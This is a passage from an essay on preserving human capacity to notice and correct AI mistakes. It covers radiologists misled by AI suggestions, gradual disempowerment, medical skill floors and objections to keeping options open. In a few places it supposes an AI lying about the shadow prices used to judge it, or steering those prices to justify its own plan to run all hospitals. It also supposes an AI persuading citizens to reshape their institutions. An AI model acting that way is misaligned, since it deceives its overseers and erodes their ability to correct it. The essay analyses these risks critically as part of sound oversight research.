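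Even experts find it hard to notice the mistakes of a system they trust. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5 per cent of scans correctly, down from 82.3 per cent, and inexperienced readers rated 19.8 per cent correctly, down from 79.7 per cent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in real use, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

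People working individually cannot detect some mistakes. Hundreds of American hospitals used a computer model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had not noticed because each saw one patient at a time. Correcting an AI therefore takes both skilled people and institutions that collect and compare results. The country could ensure that every doctor had a minimum level of skill and still have no such institution.

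In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) believe that humanity should maintain and expand its agency, and infer that people themselves must choose what the most powerful systems aim at. To find out what people want, they would collect everyone's considered judgements about possible futures and use AI to improve the deliberation. This could give more people a say than elections do, but it protects dissent only if people can reach their judgements without depending on the AI they are judging, and can do something about it if the AI ignores them.

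*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains why people might lose that power even if no AI seized it. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, the people who run these institutions have less reason to listen to everyone else. Each replacement may be worthwhile on its own, but together they leave people with no leverage. A floor on human influence would therefore have to apply to all these replacements together, just as a region needs a limit on the total area of marsh that farmers may drain.

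At least one developer treats the ability to correct mistakes as a priority. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wrote that the transition to powerful AI was unlikely to go perfectly, and that it wanted humanity to be well placed to correct its mistakes. For that, enough people must be able to recognise a serious mistake and enough others must be able to act on the warning, but not every doctor has to keep every skill.

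### Where does the comparison with nature break down?

Ecologists can use an undisturbed marsh as a reference condition, but a parliament has no undisturbed state to use in this way. People have a right to change their institutions, and many institutions that earlier generations wanted to preserve were unjust. A rule that kept the present parliament unchanged would therefore reduce people's options. The standard for the marsh's function is a better model. A parliament's function might be to let citizens find out what the government is doing, object to it and replace it. As long as they could still do these things, citizens could change almost everything else about the parliament. Even so, observers might not be able to tell whether citizens had changed an institution for their own reasons or because a very persuasive AI had led them to want the change.

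Unlike a forest, a superintelligent AI might also invent ways to replace what is lost. For example, it might develop a way to train a competent doctor in one year instead of ten. The loss of medical skill would then be easy to reverse, and fewer capacities would count as critical. DesRoches would accept this in principle, since he thinks new technology can make even water replaceable. But if the training depends on the AI, it will be unavailable in the years when people need it. As in Figge's portfolio, a backup that fails together with the thing it backs up adds no safety. Only substitutes that work without the AI, such as printed courses with human teachers, can justify a lower floor.

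The AI might also estimate the shadow prices people use to judge it. A government needs these prices to know whether its losses of skill are worth the gains, and a superintelligent AI could probably calculate them better than any economist. The AI might lie, but even correct prices could be dangerous because, as on Hartwick's island, they depend on what will happen later. If an AI intends to run all hospitals forever, it can truthfully report that human medical skill is worth almost nothing, because on that path nobody will ever use it. Its plan would have produced the price that justifies the plan. An economist who prices a forest has far less influence over what happens to it.

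Independent auditors could check the AI's figures, but they might not understand them. It would be safer to set a few floors without using those weights. The government would then waste some money, for example on preserving skills that nobody needs again, but it would not have to trust the AI to judge how much the means of controlling it are worth.

The last difference is the strongest support for a floor. When the town exchanges its forest for a school, it can still judge whether the exchange was good. If the school disappoints, the townspeople can complain, vote out the mayor and plant trees. People who exchange their capacity to choose for better diagnoses or better laws lose what they would need to judge the exchange. They also can't accept a further substitute, because accepting is a choice. Raz's conditions for autonomy support this, since more options are of little use to people who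 can no longer judge between them.

This argument doesn't forbid delegation. Voters let representatives write laws, and patients let surgeons operate. In both cases people usually keep the power to choose somebody else next time. An AI that drafts laws could be in a similar position if parliament could reject its drafts and dismiss it, and if members understood enough to know when to do so.

### Objections to keeping options open

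Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing suffering on a vast scale, objects that future people may choose badly. He was answering the argument that humanity should first make sure it survives and leave the hard moral questions to its descendants, who could decide not to settle space if they concluded that it would cause too much suffering. Gloor replies that people careful and kind enough to make that decision would already have avoided most terrible futures. Such people are not in control in the futures that go worst, so the option not to settle space is least likely to be used where it would do the most good.

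The same objection applies to an AI that people can withdraw. If a dictator controls the off switch and the AI helps him oppress everyone else, the switch doesn't protect them. But if the decision isn't left open, someone has to settle it now, and people today, or their AI, may also choose badly. Gloor accepts that keeping options open has some value, because later people will know more about the world and about ethics. His argument supports protecting the conditions for good choices, such as free debate and a wide distribution of power, more than it supports making the choice early.

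A second objection is that delay harms people now. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. A country that screens a million women a year could miss about 1,400 cancers at screening for each year it delays adopting AI support. The trial did not measure deaths, but some of the women whose cancers were missed would probably have benefited from earlier treatment. After the Polish study, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summarised one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and said the other side might answer that an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale.

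Anyone who values options has to count these patients, because those who die of a missed cancer lose all their options. But people can preserve a skill without refusing the AI. Suppose the country's doctors diagnosed a tenth of the 100,000 patients without help, and this kept their skill at its present level. There would be 1,500 fewer correct diagnoses a year, but 30,000 more in any year when the AI failed. The practice would be worthwhile if the AI failed more often than about one year in twenty.

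Doctors might do even better by recording their own diagnosis of every patient before they look at the AI's. This would take more time but would not cause any more missed diagnoses. Sánchez describes a similar approach, in which doctors form their own hypotheses first and then treat the AI's answer as one piece of evidence. He says the idea still needs testing. If neither method preserved the skill, the country would have to choose between helping patients today and protecting safety later, and a general preference for keeping options open would not be enough to decide.

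The remaining objection is that some of the options kept open would be terrible. If a person can release an engineered virus, a method that counts options would count this ability as a gain. Foster's effective freedom gives no credit for an option that is never anybody's favourite, but somebody might want to release the virus. The best reply is that one person's option can destroy everyone else's. An AI that protected everybody's options together would have good reason to take the virus away, just as governments already restrict dangerous pathogens.

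That reply works when an option would obviously leave other people with fewer options, but it works less well when people want to give up their own. Suppose a large majority votes to let the AI write all laws forever, irreversibly. If the AI refuses, it overrules people alive now, but if it agrees, it takes the same choice away from everyone born later. Its designers have to decide in advance whether a generation may give away a power that later generations would need to reverse that decision. They cannot avoid the problem by asking the AI to stay neutral.
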